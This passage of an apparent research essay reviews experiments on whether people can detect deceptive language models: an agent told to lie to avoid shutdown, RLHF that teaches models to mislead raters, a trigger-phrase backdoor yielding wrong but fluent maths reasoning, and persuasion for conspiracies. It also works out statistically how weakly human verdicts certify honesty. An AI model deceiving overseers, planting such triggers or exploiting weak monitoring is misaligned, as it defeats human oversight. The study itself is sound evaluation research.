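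Forty-six faces are too few to rule out a modest link between looks and cheating. But Rule and colleagues also found no difference in rated trustworthiness between corporate criminals and other executives, or between military criminals and heroes, and the pooled correlation across these studies was 0.03. However, they cite two earlier studies in which people who looked trustworthy cooperated more in economic games. Some other positive results may be due to the choice of photographs. Raters who saw police mug shots of arrested minor celebrities gave them an average trustworthiness score of 3.1 out of 7, compared with 4.2 for Nobel Peace Prize winners. When Rule and colleagues used press photographs of the same celebrities instead, both groups scored about 4.0.

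### What carries over to a model that writes text

Suppose a user tells a model that her father has died, and it replies that it is heartbroken for her. The model has no facial muscles that could reveal a different feeling, and a written reply has no counterpart to movement, the cue that helped viewers most in the face studies. Developers train models on large amounts of text by people who felt what they wrote, so there is little reason to expect the reply to be clumsy in the way an improvised fake is.

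Scoring a judge's answer is harder than finding cues. Researchers knew whether the toy had popped out for the students, and they could ask the women in the photographs how they had felt. Even then, Zloteanu and Krumhuber note, some scholars think that nobody can verify what another person feels. For a language model, there isn't even an agreed proxy for sincerity. Nobody has established that events such as news of a death produce feelings in a model, and asking the model only produces more text whose sincerity is in question. Without a criterion, the hit rate, the false-alarm rate and d′ are all undefined. A high score for sincere concern measures how the model comes across to people, and an evaluator has no grounds for calling that impression accurate.

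Some of a model's claims can be checked, even though there is no agreed test for claims about feelings, such as "I am worried about you." For example, if a model says "I checked the dose against two sources," a log can show whether it looked anything up. An evaluation can score judges on the claims that can be checked and record their impressions of the model's feelings separately.

Judgments of a model's character are also hard to check. Carney and colleagues could compare strangers' ratings of people's personalities with reports from friends and parents who had known those people for years, but no one has known a newly released model that long. In *On trusting chatbots*, Magnus (2025) surveys how people decide whether to believe more familiar sources and argues that chatbots present a new challenge.

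### Friendly chatbots and false answers

Judges will respond to a model's manner even if it tells them nothing about honesty. In research on human lies, the strongest influence on whether judges believed a speaker was how competent the speaker seemed. Recent experiments show that a chatbot's style can also affect whether people believe it.

Liao and Sundar, in *Chat but Verify*, told 477 people that they were helping to test a new AI health assistant. Each person sent it one question from a prepared list and got false information back, in either a more or a less conversational style. One of the false claims was that ginger can be more effective than chemotherapy against cancer, according to *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find* (McVerry, 2026), a news report from Penn State, where Sundar works. People found the more conversational version more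 credible. Liao and Sundar think this is because people normally see machines as mechanical, blind to emotion and incapable of subjective judgement, and a conversational style keeps this view from coming to mind.

The experiment also varied whether people could check the answer. Some saw only a small warning icon, some had to click a button to verify the information before continuing, some could click if they wished, and some had no such option. The icon alone did not make people more sceptical. Trust fell only among those who clicked, and nearly half of those given the choice clicked. They may have been more doubtful to begin with, so it is hard to tell how much the optional button itself lowered their trust.

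These results are about whether people believe errors, not whether they can detect lies, because nobody asked the participants if the assistant was deceiving them. Because every answer was false, the experiment can't show whether the friendly style made people worse at telling true answers from false ones (a lower d′ in signal detection terms) or only readier to believe any answer (a shifted threshold).

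Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) studied something closer to deception in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*. Across four experiments, 3,996 Americans discussed a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with a model that was told to argue for or against it and allowed to lie. Participants rated the model as more informative and more collaborative when it argued for the conspiracy, and they reported more trust in AI afterwards. An honesty evaluation based on those ratings would have scored the model higher when it promoted the conspiracy. Later corrections reversed the change in participants' beliefs.

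In *Polite AI mitigates user susceptibility to AI hallucinations*, Pak, Rovira and McLaughlin gave people a difficult quiz and varied how polite the chatbot was. People were less susceptible to hallucinations, which are false statements that a model presents as fact, when the chatbot was polite. This finding and the earlier one on conversational style may both be right, since politeness differs from a conversational style and a hard quiz differs from a single health question. An evaluator can test whether manner affects her own judges by giving them the same true and false answers in a warm version and a plain one. Because the content is identical, any change in their verdicts must come from the manner.

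## Experiments in which people judged deceptive language models

Experiments on how people respond to deceptive language models have measured detection, trust and persuasion. In a detection experiment, people say which speaker or answer is deceptive, and the researchers know whether they are right. In a trust experiment, people say whether they would rely on an answer. In a persuasion experiment, the researchers record whether people change their minds. Someone could believe a false claim from a model they suspected, or distrust a model that had been honest throughout, so results on trust and persuasion are only indirect evidence of whether people can tell when a model is deceiving them.

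### RogueAI: two suspects, one allowed to deceive

RogueAI, the web game with two agents, measures how well people detect deception. Candussio and colleagues ran it for three days at an Italian science festival, using GPT-4.1, an older OpenAI model, for both agents. Each player read a short case file. In one case, someone had sent the organisers an insulting message from the festival's email account, and both agents were suspects. The player could ask each agent up to four questions, in any order, and neither agent saw the other's conversation. The player then chose one agent to shut off, and the game revealed whether the choice was right.

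The researchers told both agents that the one found guilty would be shut off, and that they should persuade the player to spare them. They instructed one agent never to lie or mislead, and told the other that it had committed the offence and could lie if that helped it survive. Because the guilty agent could also tell the truth, no single question was sure to expose it.

Visitors started 467 games and finished 415. They identified the deceptive agent in 235 of them, or 56.6%, compared with 50% for guessing. The 95% confidence interval, which shows how far chance alone could plausibly have moved that figure, is

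0.566 ± 1.96 × √(0.566 × 0.434 / 415) = 0.566 ± 0.048

or about 52% to 61%. The players probably did better than guessing, but perhaps only barely.

This calculation treats the 415 games as independent, but they may not have been. Players could repeat a case with the roles reshuffled, and the researchers kept no personal details, so the number of people who played is unknown. If some people played several times, the true interval is wider. Repeat players had also seen the answers to their earlier games, and the analysis does not separate out any effect of that feedback.

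The players' score converts to d′ in the same way as the choice between paired photographs of real and pretended emotion:

d′ = √2 × z(0.566) = 1.41 × 0.167 = 0.24

with a range of about 0.07 to 0.41. Judges of human lies have a d′ of about 0.20 to 0.24, so the festival players were about as good at spotting a deceptive model as people are at spotting a lying stranger. An unbiased judge with a d′ of 0.24 who met only one agent would be right about 55% of the time.

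The match may be partly a coincidence. The players were a convenience sample, and nobody recorded how much they had used chatbots. They could also ask questions, which most judges in the human studies could not. The d′ conversion corrects for having a second agent but not for being able to ask questions, so the players needed more help to reach the same score. The deceptive agent had also been instructed to play a culprit in a story. A model that misleads people because of something it learned in training might be easier or harder to detect.

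RogueAI also can't show how often people miss deception they have no reason to expect. Its players had to name one agent as deceptive, so they couldn't judge both honest, whereas the woman with the tick box can believe everything she hears.

### What did not help the players

Candussio and colleagues read the transcripts and compared the results of different ways of questioning. The figures in the last column for players who asked fewer than eight questions and for players who asked no hypothetical questions can be calculated from the totals they report.

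| What the player did | Share of games | Correct when they did | Correct when they didn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asked all eight questions | 39% | 56.4% | 56.7% |
| Accused an agent directly | 37% | 50.6% | 60.2% |
| Asked about a factual detail of the case | 43% | 52.8% | 59.5% |
| Asked what the other agent would say, or similar | 7% | 57.1% | 56.6% |

Players most commonly asked both agents nearly the same questions, doing so in 65% of games. Winners did this slightly more often than losers, but the difference could be due to chance.

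Direct accusations had the worst results. Players who made one were right in 78 of 154 games, about what guessing would produce, while players who didn't were right in 157 of 261. If accusations made no difference, a gap this large would still appear about 6% of the time. Candussio and colleagues suggest that accusers had already made up their minds, and that an accusation gave the agent a chance to deny it convincingly. But players may also have made accusations because they were stuck, in which case the difficulty of the game, rather than the accusation, would explain the wrong answers.

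The same problem affects the figures for the number of questions. Players chose when to stop, so those who used all eight questions may have been the ones who still couldn't decide. Showing whether more questions help would require an experiment that assigned the number at random.

Factual questions had a weakness in this game, because players had no logs or witnesses to check the answers against. The truthful agent could also look guilty. In a case about stolen bank passwords, it had been shut down for about an hour around the time of the theft, found this embarrassing, and was instructed to mention it only if the player asked about that period. If a player asked both agents for an alibi, both answers could sound suspicious.

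Players were right in 59.9% of games about the email and 55.4% of those about the passwords. They were right in only 46.7% of games in which a villain impersonated a superhero, where the deceptive agent had to keep up a false identity as well as a false story. These differences could also be due to chance.

### The clue that players missed

The deceptive agent differed in style from the truthful one. It asked the player an average of 0.36 questions per answer, compared with 0.12 for the truthful agent. It used hedging words such as "perhaps" and "probably" in 29.8% of its answers, compared with 16.6%, and its answers were slightly shorter (70.7 words on average, compared with 75.1).

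Candussio and colleagues fitted a logistic regression, a formula that weighs several clues, to these three features and the use of ellipses. It identified the deceptive agent in 75.6% of games, a d′ of about 0.98, which is four times the players'. Questions put back to the player carried the most weight, followed by hedging, and length carried the least. Choosing the agent that used fewer words was right 60.8% of the time, or in about 17 more games than the players got right, a difference that could be luck.

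In research on human lies, judges seem to fail mainly because the cues are weak. That explanation fits RogueAI less well, since the players had fairly strong clues and did not use them. The useful clues were in how an agent said things. The players may have been unable to notice them, or they may have been paying attention to what the agent said instead, which is what accusations, factual questions and comparisons of the two stories all test.

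This may well be a habit, since nobody told the players to pay attention to style. The formula had a large advantage over first-time players because it had been fitted to hundreds of finished games in which the culprit was known. Counting how often each agent answers a question with a question takes no special talent. A researcher could give that advice to a randomly chosen half of the players and see whether they did better. Until someone runs that test, the gap between 56.6% and 75.6% describes only untrained players, and we don't know how much they could learn to improve.

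But advice would probably not close the whole gap. In *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (2025), people judged deception with the help of a lie-detection model. The researchers measured performance by AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen lie gets a higher deception score than a randomly chosen truth, so 0.5 is guessing. The more accurate of two models scored 0.90 by itself, but people who saw its predictions scored only 0.76. They did much better than people advised by a poor model (0.57), but would have done better still if they had copied the good model every time.

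Treating returned questions as a sign of deception might also fail with other models. The researchers instructed the deceptive agent to "divert" when the player asked about its part in the offence, and asking a question back is an easy way to do that, so the clue may depend largely on one word in the prompt. The researchers tested the formula on games they had not used to fit it, but those games had the same model, instructions and three cases. A judge who distrusted returned questions might accuse an honest model that was only asking what she meant.

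### When training rewards what people approve

In RogueAI, the researchers told a model to deceive. A model might also become misleading without being told to, because many developers train models on human approval. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate a model's answers, a second model called a reward model learns to predict the ratings, and developers then adjust the first model so that its answers get high predicted ratings. If the raters can't see an error, the answer that contains it is rated as highly as a correct one.

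Suppose a model gives 100 wrong answers, and raters would reject 60 and accept 40. Training makes the kinds of answer that raters reject less likely. If the model can't work out the right answers, it can still get higher ratings by making its wrong ones resemble the 40 that raters accepted. After training, it might still give 100 wrong answers, but raters might accept 65 of them. This can happen even if the model doesn't detect that any of them are wrong.

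Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, looked for this effect in two small models. In one experiment, 35 experienced readers saw which of two answers the model chose to a question about a long passage, along with its argument. They had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the other, ten students with programming experience had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and could run their own tests on it. The researchers calculated a false-positive rate, the share of wrong answers that people accepted as right. Despite its name, this is closer to the share of lies that a judge misses than to a false-alarm rate.

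| Task and source of the training reward | Wrong answers accepted before RLHF | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, ratings of similar arguments | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, general preferences of chatbot users | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, the two simplest tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The increases are 24.1, 23.5 and 18.3 percentage points, while the models barely improved at the tasks. The comparison covers only questions that a model got wrong both before and after training, so the increases are not just due to harder questions. With the first reading reward, the evaluators misjudged 58.5% of all answers, which is worse than chance.

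After training, the errors were harder to see. An untrained model might begin by defending one answer and end by defending the other, but the trained model's arguments were more consistent and its invented evidence was more convincing. In one case, it supported a wrong answer about academic publishing with made-up economic statistics, and the evaluator gave the statistics as a reason for agreeing. Incorrect programs also became harder to read, and some passed every test the evaluators wrote.

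None of this proves that the models lied, because the evaluators judged accuracy and nobody established what the models believed. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) makes the same distinction for invented references, which can earn approval because raters skip the laborious task of checking them. Strategic deception would also require the model to represent a difference between what it believes and what it reports, and to act on that difference.

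Wen and colleagues also tried a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activity. It was almost perfect at spotting bad programs from a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write them, but little better than guessing on the models trained with RLHF. This doesn't settle whether those models' internal activity contained information that their answers were wrong. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* points out that a probe may fail on a new task only because what it learned on the old one doesn't transfer.

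Later work casts doubt on how the models came to be misleading. *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, by Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, examined the code and found that training had cut the reading passages so short that about 86–88% of the examples no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The reward model never saw the passage. The model being trained could not learn to answer correctly, and the reward model could not reward it for doing so, so it could learn only to argue persuasively. When the researchers reran the training, the model chose the same letter, A or B, about 98% of the time.

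They then repeated one of the three set-ups with a newer model and the full passages. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and the model no longer gained reward while getting worse at the task. When they used the newer model with the incomplete passages, accuracy stayed near chance, but the model still did not gain reward while getting worse. They did not repeat the part with human evaluators. They also found that about a third of the programming problems had been cut short, but they did not rerun the training for that task.

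The original researchers replied, in *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, that shortened inputs are common in practice. They had withheld the passage from the reward model to imitate raters who have no time to check a long text. Some raters do work this way, but the 2024 paper presented its training as standard, and the critics' results suggest that giving the reward model more information during training can have the opposite effect.

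The evaluators accepted more wrong answers from the trained models, so the experiment is still good evidence that people can get worse at judging a model as it becomes more convincing. However, it is weak evidence that ordinary RLHF makes models misleading. Chandna and colleagues still accept that training on human approval creates an incentive to mislead, and say that this has happened in real products trained on user feedback.

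### Trust after thirty seconds

In *DecepChain*, Shen, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained small models to get mathematics problems wrong whenever the prompt included a trigger phrase, such as "What do you think?", while writing out their reasoning as fluently as usual. They started with the models' own mistakes, so the faulty reasoning already looked natural. Further training rewarded wrong answers when the trigger was present and right answers when it was not.

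Fifteen people each saw 150 problems with a model's response and had 30 seconds per response to choose "Trust" or "Don't Trust". They trusted the deceptive responses nearly as often as those of an ordinary model. They trusted responses made by an older method much less often, by more than 25 percentage points on average. The older method tends to leave strange phrases in the reasoning.

This measures hasty trust, because the instructions told people to go by whether the reasoning looked plausible at first glance, not to check it step by step. People might have found many of the errors if they had looked. On one set of competition problems, the ordinary models were right only about 13% of the time, so most of their responses to those problems were probably wrong too. If so, equal trust on those problems means that people were equally willing to accept wrong answers from both kinds of model.

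The experiment still reasonably approximates what happens when a user skims an answer and moves on. If an evaluator gives judges long transcripts and little time, their verdicts may also be based on skimming.

### Rewrites that sound true

A language model can also reword a lie that somebody else has written. In *Adversarial Attacks Reveal Divergent Deception Competence in Humans and Generative Language Models*, Pfründer, Loconte and colleagues (2026) asked people and a model, Llama 3.3, to rewrite short personal accounts so that a lie looked true, or a truth looked like a lie, without changing the meaning. A software classifier, which had been right on 78% of such accounts, judged each attempt. The writer then saw the verdict and could try again, up to ten times.

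| Task | People succeeded | Llama 3.3 succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Make a lie look true | 52.7% | 90.6% |
| Make a truth look like a lie | 52.2% | 4.2% |

People changed the text differently depending on their goal. To make a truth look like a lie, for instance, they added words about thinking and reduced the sensory detail. Llama made much the same changes whatever its goal, and those changes made accounts look true.

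The model had some of this effect even when the prompt didn't mention deception. When the researchers asked it only to paraphrase the accounts, the classifier accepted 35.4% of the lies as true after a single rewrite, but judged only 0.8% of the truths to be lies. Asking a model to tidy up a false story may therefore also remove some of the signs that it is false.

Software, not people, judged whether the rewritten accounts were honest, and the results for one classifier may not hold for others. The lies also came from human writers, so the study doesn't show how a model's own lies read. Still, it suggests why RogueAI's clues may be unreliable. The deceptive agent there gave itself away while dodging questions, but a model that only has to write a smooth account isn't being questioned.

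### Persuasion without an advantage for truth

If people could easily sense deception, a model that argued for something false should persuade them less than one that argued for something true. Costello and colleagues tested this with conspiracy theories, nearly all of them false. Participants rated their belief in a theory from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. In the first experiment, a version of GPT-4o with its safeguards removed raised belief by 13.6 points when it argued for the theory and lowered it by 12.1 points when it argued against. The standard version raised belief by 11.9 points and lowered it by 12.9. The difference in size between the rise and the fall was not statistically reliable for either version.

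Among newer models, Claude Opus 4.6 shifted people's belief by 23.2 points when it argued for a conspiracy theory and 17.1 when it argued against one. Gemini 3 Pro shifted it more when arguing against (25.3 points) than for (16.1). GPT-5.2 mostly did not follow the instruction to promote conspiracies, and people who talked to it under that instruction ended up believing the theory less.

Arguing for the truth did have some advantages. In the first experiment, 16% of participants moved by 40 points or more when the model argued against the conspiracy, compared with 7% when it argued for it. Across the newer models, arguments against a theory also had much more effect than arguments for it on what people said they would post on social media.

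In *Large Language Models Are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Human Persuaders*, Schoenegger, Salvi and colleagues (2025) gave people a quiz with bonuses for the most accurate players. Players followed Claude 3.5 Sonnet 88.6% of the time when it steered them towards the right answer and 45.7% of the time when it steered them towards a wrong one. This apparently much larger advantage for truth seems to come mostly from what the players already knew, since people who took the quiz alone were right 70.2% of the time. Honest advice raised accuracy by 12.2 points and misleading advice lowered it by 15.1, but the difference in size between these two effects is not reliable. People who ask a model about unfamiliar subjects lack the protection of prior knowledge.

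Both studies measured persuasion without asking people to judge whether the model was lying. Costello and colleagues came closest, with a question about bias. In their first experiment, participants rated the model as about equally unbiased whichever side it took. Participants in the first two experiments also rated it as more informative and collaborative when it promoted a conspiracy. In a pooled analysis of all four experiments, however, the model received better overall ratings when it argued against a conspiracy, so the ratings do not consistently favour the misleading model.

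In the third experiment, the researchers told the model to use only accurate arguments. When it argued for conspiracies, the average increase in belief fell to 4.6 points, while the decrease when it argued against them stayed at about 11. Part of the drop came from conversations in which the model refused to argue for the conspiracy. But it could still mislead people by choosing suggestive facts and leaving out their context. Even in the quarter of conversations with the most accurate claims, belief in the conspiracy rose by 5 to 12 points, depending on the experiment. A judge who checked those conversations claim by claim would find few falsehoods, although the model had been told to persuade people of a conclusion that was nearly always false.

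## Calculating what human verdicts can certify

An evaluator who wants to know how far to trust a judge's verdict needs the judge's hit rate and false-alarm rate for the model she is testing. Experiments with deceptive models seldom provide both, so every judge in this example has a hit rate of 0.47 and a false-alarm rate of 0.39, the averages Bond and DePaulo found for people judging strangers.

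### One verdict

Suppose the woman with the tick box marks one statement "honest". With the borrowed rates, an honest statement gets that mark 61% of the time and a lie gets it 53% of the time. The likelihood ratio is the first figure divided by the second:

likelihood ratio = 0.61 / 0.53 = 1.15

The mark is only 1.15 times as likely when the statement is honest as when it is a lie. Multiplying the earlier odds of honesty by this ratio gives the new odds. Someone who gave the statement a 50% chance of being honest, or odds of 1 to 1, should move to 1.15 to 1, or 53.5%. Someone who started at 90%, or 9 to 1, should move to about 10.4 to 1, or 91.2%. If a hospital reports 91% confidence after such a test, it had nearly all of that confidence before the test.

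A mark of "lie" is hardly more informative. Its likelihood ratio is 0.47/0.39, or 1.21, which raises a 10% suspicion to 11.8%.

These figures apply to a single statement, but the hospital wants to know about the model's disposition to be honest. Suppose one model never lies and another lies in 10% of its statements. People would mark a randomly chosen statement "honest" 61% of the time if it came from the first model and 60.2% of the time if it came from the second. One "honest" mark therefore has a likelihood ratio of 1.013, which raises a 50% chance that the model is the honest one to 50.3%.

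More verdicts would help if each judge's errors were independent of the others'. Twenty-one "honest" verdicts in a row would then raise the probability that a statement is honest from 50% to 95%. But each judge has a 39% chance of calling an honest statement a lie, so an honest statement would get 21 such verdicts in a row only about 3 times in 100,000. An evaluator with many judges therefore has to count their votes instead of requiring them all to agree.

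### A hundred judges

Suppose 100 people judge the same statement separately. If it is a lie, about 47 of them will say so. If it is true, about 39 will still call it a lie. Chance moves either count by about 4.9 votes, measured as one standard deviation, so the gap between a lie and a truth is

(47 − 39) / 4.9 = 1.6 standard deviations

compared with 0.16 for a single vote. An evaluator who called the statement a lie whenever at least 43 judges did so would be right about 79% of the time, if lies and truths were equally common.

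She could choose 43 only if she already knew the judges' two rates. A majority vote would do much worse. The usual argument for large panels is the Condorcet jury theorem, which says that a majority becomes almost certain to be right as the panel grows, if the voters are independent and each is right more than half the time. These judges catch only 47% of lies, so a majority vote among 100 of them would catch about 24%, and a majority vote among 1,000 would catch about 3%.

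Independence is the other condition, and judges of the same statement are unlikely to meet it. When their errors are correlated, a panel carries as much information as a smaller number of independent judges:

effective judges = n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

Here n is the number of judges and r is the average correlation between the errors of any two. With a correlation of 0.1, 100 judges count as 100/10.9, or about nine, independent judges. The separation between lies and truths falls from 1.6 standard deviations to about 0.5, and the evaluator would be right about 60% of the time. Recruiting more people would hardly help, because the effective number cannot exceed 1/r, or ten.

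This can happen even if the judges never talk to each other. Suppose half of all lies are convincing, and only 31% of judges catch those, while 63% catch the rest. The average hit rate is still 47%, and the correlation between two judges' verdicts on lies is about 0.1. The judges tend to make the same mistakes because they have all read the same lie. If it is a convincing one, about 31 of 100 judges would call it a lie, eight fewer than would call an average truth a lie. A second panel would return nearly the same count, and the evaluator might take the agreement as confirmation.

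The figure of 0.1 is an assumption, but not an extreme one. In the study of faces and cheating, two people's trustworthiness ratings of the same photographs had an average correlation of 0.20. At that level, 100 judges would count as about five independent ones.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measured shared errors among nine language models from seven developers. Each model judged how two sentences were related, for example whether one contradicted the other. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so the nine models were equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. The panel's majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, barely more than the best single model (71.8%). Independent voters with the same error rates would have been right about 94% of the time. All nine models were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items, when fewer than one such item would be expected if their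 errors were independent.

Kohli also tried giving some models more weight than others, but no reliable method recovered more than 11% of the shortfall. Telling the models to reason step by step made their errors more alike. Combining models from different developers also helped little, because they shared errors almost as much as models from the same developer.

People did better, with Kohli estimating that ten human annotators on the same kinds of task were worth 4.0 to 5.8 independent votes, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.08 to 0.16. This estimate may be too favourable to people, because Kohli took the majority label of 100 annotators as the correct answer, so a mistake most people make would not count as an error. The annotators were also classifying sentences rather than looking for lies.

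### Estimating how often a model lies

An evaluator may care more about how often a model lies than about whether any one statement is a lie. The share of statements that judges call lies is a bad estimate of that rate. These judges would flag 39% of statements from a model that never lied and 47% from a model that always lied, so the flagged share would rise by only eight percentage points as the true lie rate went from 0 to 100%.

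Epidemiologists have the same problem when they estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published a correction in 1978. The flagged share consists of the lies that judges catch and the truths that they wrongly flag:

flagged share = hit rate × lie rate + false-alarm rate × (1 − lie rate)

Solving for the lie rate gives

lie rate = (flagged share − false-alarm rate) / (hit rate − false-alarm rate)

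*The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* (Edwards, Zivich and colleagues, 2026) applies this correction to HIV tests. Of 225 pregnant women who took a rapid test, 12 tested positive, or 5.3%. The test detects 94.1% of infections and wrongly flags 3.1% of people who are not infected, so the corrected estimate of the infection rate is 2.4%. The correction divides by the difference between the detection rate and the false-positive rate, which is 0.91 for the HIV test and 0.08 for the borrowed judges. It therefore magnifies any error about eleven times as much for the judges as for the HIV test.

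Suppose the judges flag 40% of a model's statements. The corrected lie rate is

(0.40 − 0.39) / (0.47 − 0.39) = 12.5%

But if the judges' true false-alarm rate with this model is 0.40, the answer is zero. An error of one percentage point in the false-alarm rate has moved the estimate by 12.5 points, enough to make a model that never lies appear to lie in one statement out of eight. If the true rate is 0.38, the answer is 22%. An error in the hit rate changes the estimate much less, because the hit rate applies only to lies, which are fewer than truths. An evaluator with a limited budget should therefore spend more of it on measuring how judges react to known truths. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025), which applies the correction to tests in which one model grades another, includes a method for dividing the budget to narrow the margin of error.

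The precision of the estimate also depends on the number of statements. With 1,000 statements and both rates known exactly, the standard error of the 12.5% estimate is about 19 percentage points, so the 95% interval would run from zero to about 50%. If the evaluator had estimated the rates from 1,000 known lies and 1,000 known truths, the standard error would be about 26 points. Narrowing the 95% interval to 5 points either way would take roughly 58,000 statements, even with both rates known exactly.

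The correction can also produce impossible answers. If the judges flag 37% of statements, the formula gives a lie rate of −25%. Edwards and colleagues explain that such a result means the rates don't fit the data. Chance could account for a small discrepancy, but a large one suggests that the rates came from a setting too unlike the one under study. That is a serious possibility when rates from judgements of people are applied to a language model.

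Borrowing error rates from another model is also risky. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, used software judges to compare how accurately two small models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, answered biology questions. Gemma was 4.8 points more accurate, but when one set of error rates served for both models, the corrected estimate put it 33 points behind, with a 95% interval of 19 to 49 points behind. One of the judges was much worse at assessing Gemma than Qwen. The difference between its two rates was only 0.09 for Gemma, compared with 0.38 for Qwen. Measuring the rates separately for each model removed the confident mistake, but the interval then ran from 64 points behind to 53 points ahead.

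Another method that Fiedler tested starts from a sample of answers whose correctness is already known and uses the judge's verdicts only to refine the estimate. It correctly put Gemma ahead, but by 15 points, about three times the true margin. When the judge is poor, this method gives the verdicts little weight and relies almost entirely on the known sample. An evaluator of honesty who already has ground truth for a sample of statements may therefore find that human verdicts add almost nothing.

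### Rare lies and clean runs

A model that lies rarely may not lie during the test at all. If it lies in 1% of situations and an evaluator samples 50 conversations at random, the probability that at least one contains a lie is

1 − 0.99⁵⁰ = 39.5%

A judge who catches 47% of lies would flag a deceptive conversation with a probability of only

1 − (1 − 0.01 × 0.47)⁵⁰ = 21%

This assumes that the hit rate measured on short human statements holds for whole conversations.

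She would also mistakenly flag about 19 of the 50 conversations, so the evaluator couldn't tell a correct flag from a false one. A flag would raise the probability that a conversation contains a lie only from 1% to about 1.2%.

Suppose the evaluator can check flagged conversations against records that show whether the AI lied. Among 1,000 conversations, about ten contain a lie. The judges flag roughly 391 conversations, and checking them all would turn up about five of the lies. Checking 391 conversations picked at random would turn up about four, so the judges save the evaluator very little work.

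Now suppose she checks every conversation in this way and finds no lies. The rule of three gives the highest lie rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean run. If the lie rate is p, the chance of n clean conversations is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5% and solving for p gives approximately

upper limit = 3 / n

*Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended the rule to surgeons for samples of more than 30 patients, at a time when some surgeons were reporting no deaths from new keyhole operations. After fifty clean conversations, the evaluator can say with 95% confidence that the model lies in fewer than 6% of situations like those she sampled. In the million conversations the hospital is planning, up to 60,000 could still contain a lie.

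If her checks miss some lies, the limit has to rise:

upper limit = 3 / (n × hit rate)

At a hit rate of 0.47, the limit after 50 clean conversations rises from 6% to 12.8%. If a model's lies are unusually convincing, the hit rate might be 0.20, which would raise the limit to 30%.

| To show, with 95% confidence, a lie rate below | Clean conversations needed if checks catch every lie | If checks catch 47% of lies |
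|---|---|---|
| 1% | 299 | 636 |
| 0.1% | about 3,000 | about 6,400 |

The formula corrects for missed lies but not for false alarms. Even an honest model would collect about 20 flags in 50 conversations, so the borrowed judges could never produce a run without flags by themselves. Someone has to clear each flag with evidence that doesn't depend on another judge's impression.

Existing safety tests are often too small to catch rare failures. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) reviews tests that try to get harmful answers out of models. A model that gives a harmful answer to 1 prompt in 1,000 has a 73.1% chance of passing the 313-prompt StrongREJECT test without a failure, and about a 12% chance of doing the same on the largest test in the review, which has 2,100 prompts. If a model does pass all 2,100, its failure rate is probably below about 1 in 700.

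This arithmetic holds only if the conversations are roughly independent and resemble real use. Three hundred rewordings of one question about a medicine test little more than one situation. The limit also does not apply to a model that behaves differently when it detects a test.

### Many judges or many situations

An evaluator who can pay for 1,000 verdicts can have 1,000 people judge one conversation, or have them judge many different ones. *The Number of Senders and Total Judgments Matter More Than Sample Size* (Levine, Daiku and Masip, 2022) compared such choices using real verdicts. Fifty people had each answered eight short questions, on subjects such as their favourite holiday destination, and had lied in about half of their answers. They had also judged one another's answers, which produced 19,348 usable verdicts. The researchers drew thousands of simulated experiments from these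 data, with different numbers of judges and people being judged, and recorded how much average accuracy varied between experiments.

| Total verdicts | Spread with one target and many judges | Spread with many targets and one judge |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 7.7 points | 5.5 points |
| 200 | 6.7 points | 4.2 points |
| 500 | 6.2 points | 3.2 points |
| 1,000 | 6.0 points | 2.8 points |

With a single target, ten times as many judges reduced the spread (the standard deviation of accuracy) only from 7.7 to 6.0 percentage points, because adding judges averaged out the judges' quirks but not the target's. Balanced designs had the smallest spread, about 2 points with 40 targets and 25 judges. Because only 50 people took part, the largest simulated panels must have reused many of their verdicts.

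Levine, Daiku and Masip advise researchers to collect at least 500 verdicts, with more than one from each judge. They recommend using at least 20 targets with 50 judges to keep accuracy within 10 points of its true average. However, judges in these data varied about as much as targets in how often they said "true", so a study that must estimate the false-alarm rate precisely also needs many judges.

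*Is It the Judge, the Sender, or Just the Individual Message?* (Volz, Reinhard and Müller, 2023) suggests that "many targets" can mean many messages from one model, which would help someone testing only one. Earlier studies had not separated the person speaking from the particular thing they said. This study used several messages from each person and more than 45,000 verdicts. Messages differed in how easily judges could classify them correctly, accounting for 21% of the variation in accuracy, but the people speaking did not. Most of that 21% came from whether the message was a lie or a truth. Differences between judges accounted for less than 0.01% of the variation in accuracy, but 46% of the variation in confidence.

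If models are like people in this respect, a model that fools everyone in one conversation may be easy to catch in another, so the evaluator should collect many different conversations. But models may differ from people here, because training on human approval could make their falsehoods convincing in nearly every conversation. Either way, the hospital can't use 1,000 opinions of a chat about one medicine to judge what the model does when a patient asks about a billing error.

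To measure how good her judges are, an evaluator should have many people judge the same set of known lies and truths, but to look for rare lies, she should give each judge different conversations. If 50 judges all read the same 20 conversations with a model that lies in 1% of situations, there is an 18% chance that at least one of those conversations contains a lie. If each judge reads 20 different ones, the 1,000 conversations will almost certainly contain several lies. The evaluator will still need something better than the judges' impressions to find the lies.

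### What would make verdicts more informative

Better judges would help most with single verdicts and with estimates of the lie rate. The table compares the borrowed judge with two others. One is an unbiased judge with a d′ of 0.98, the same as the formula that identified the deceptive agent in RogueAI by its style. The other is a hypothetical judge who can consult reliable records.

| Judge | Hit rate and false-alarm rate | A 50% chance of honesty, after an "honest" mark | Change in estimated lie rate per one-point error in false-alarm rate, when lies are rare | Chance of flagging a lie in 50 conversations, if 1% contain one |
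|---|---|---|---|---|
| Borrowed from judgements of people | 0.47 and 0.39 | 53.5% | 12.5 points | 21% |
| As good as the RogueAI formula | 0.69 and 0.31 | 69% | 2.6 points | 29% |
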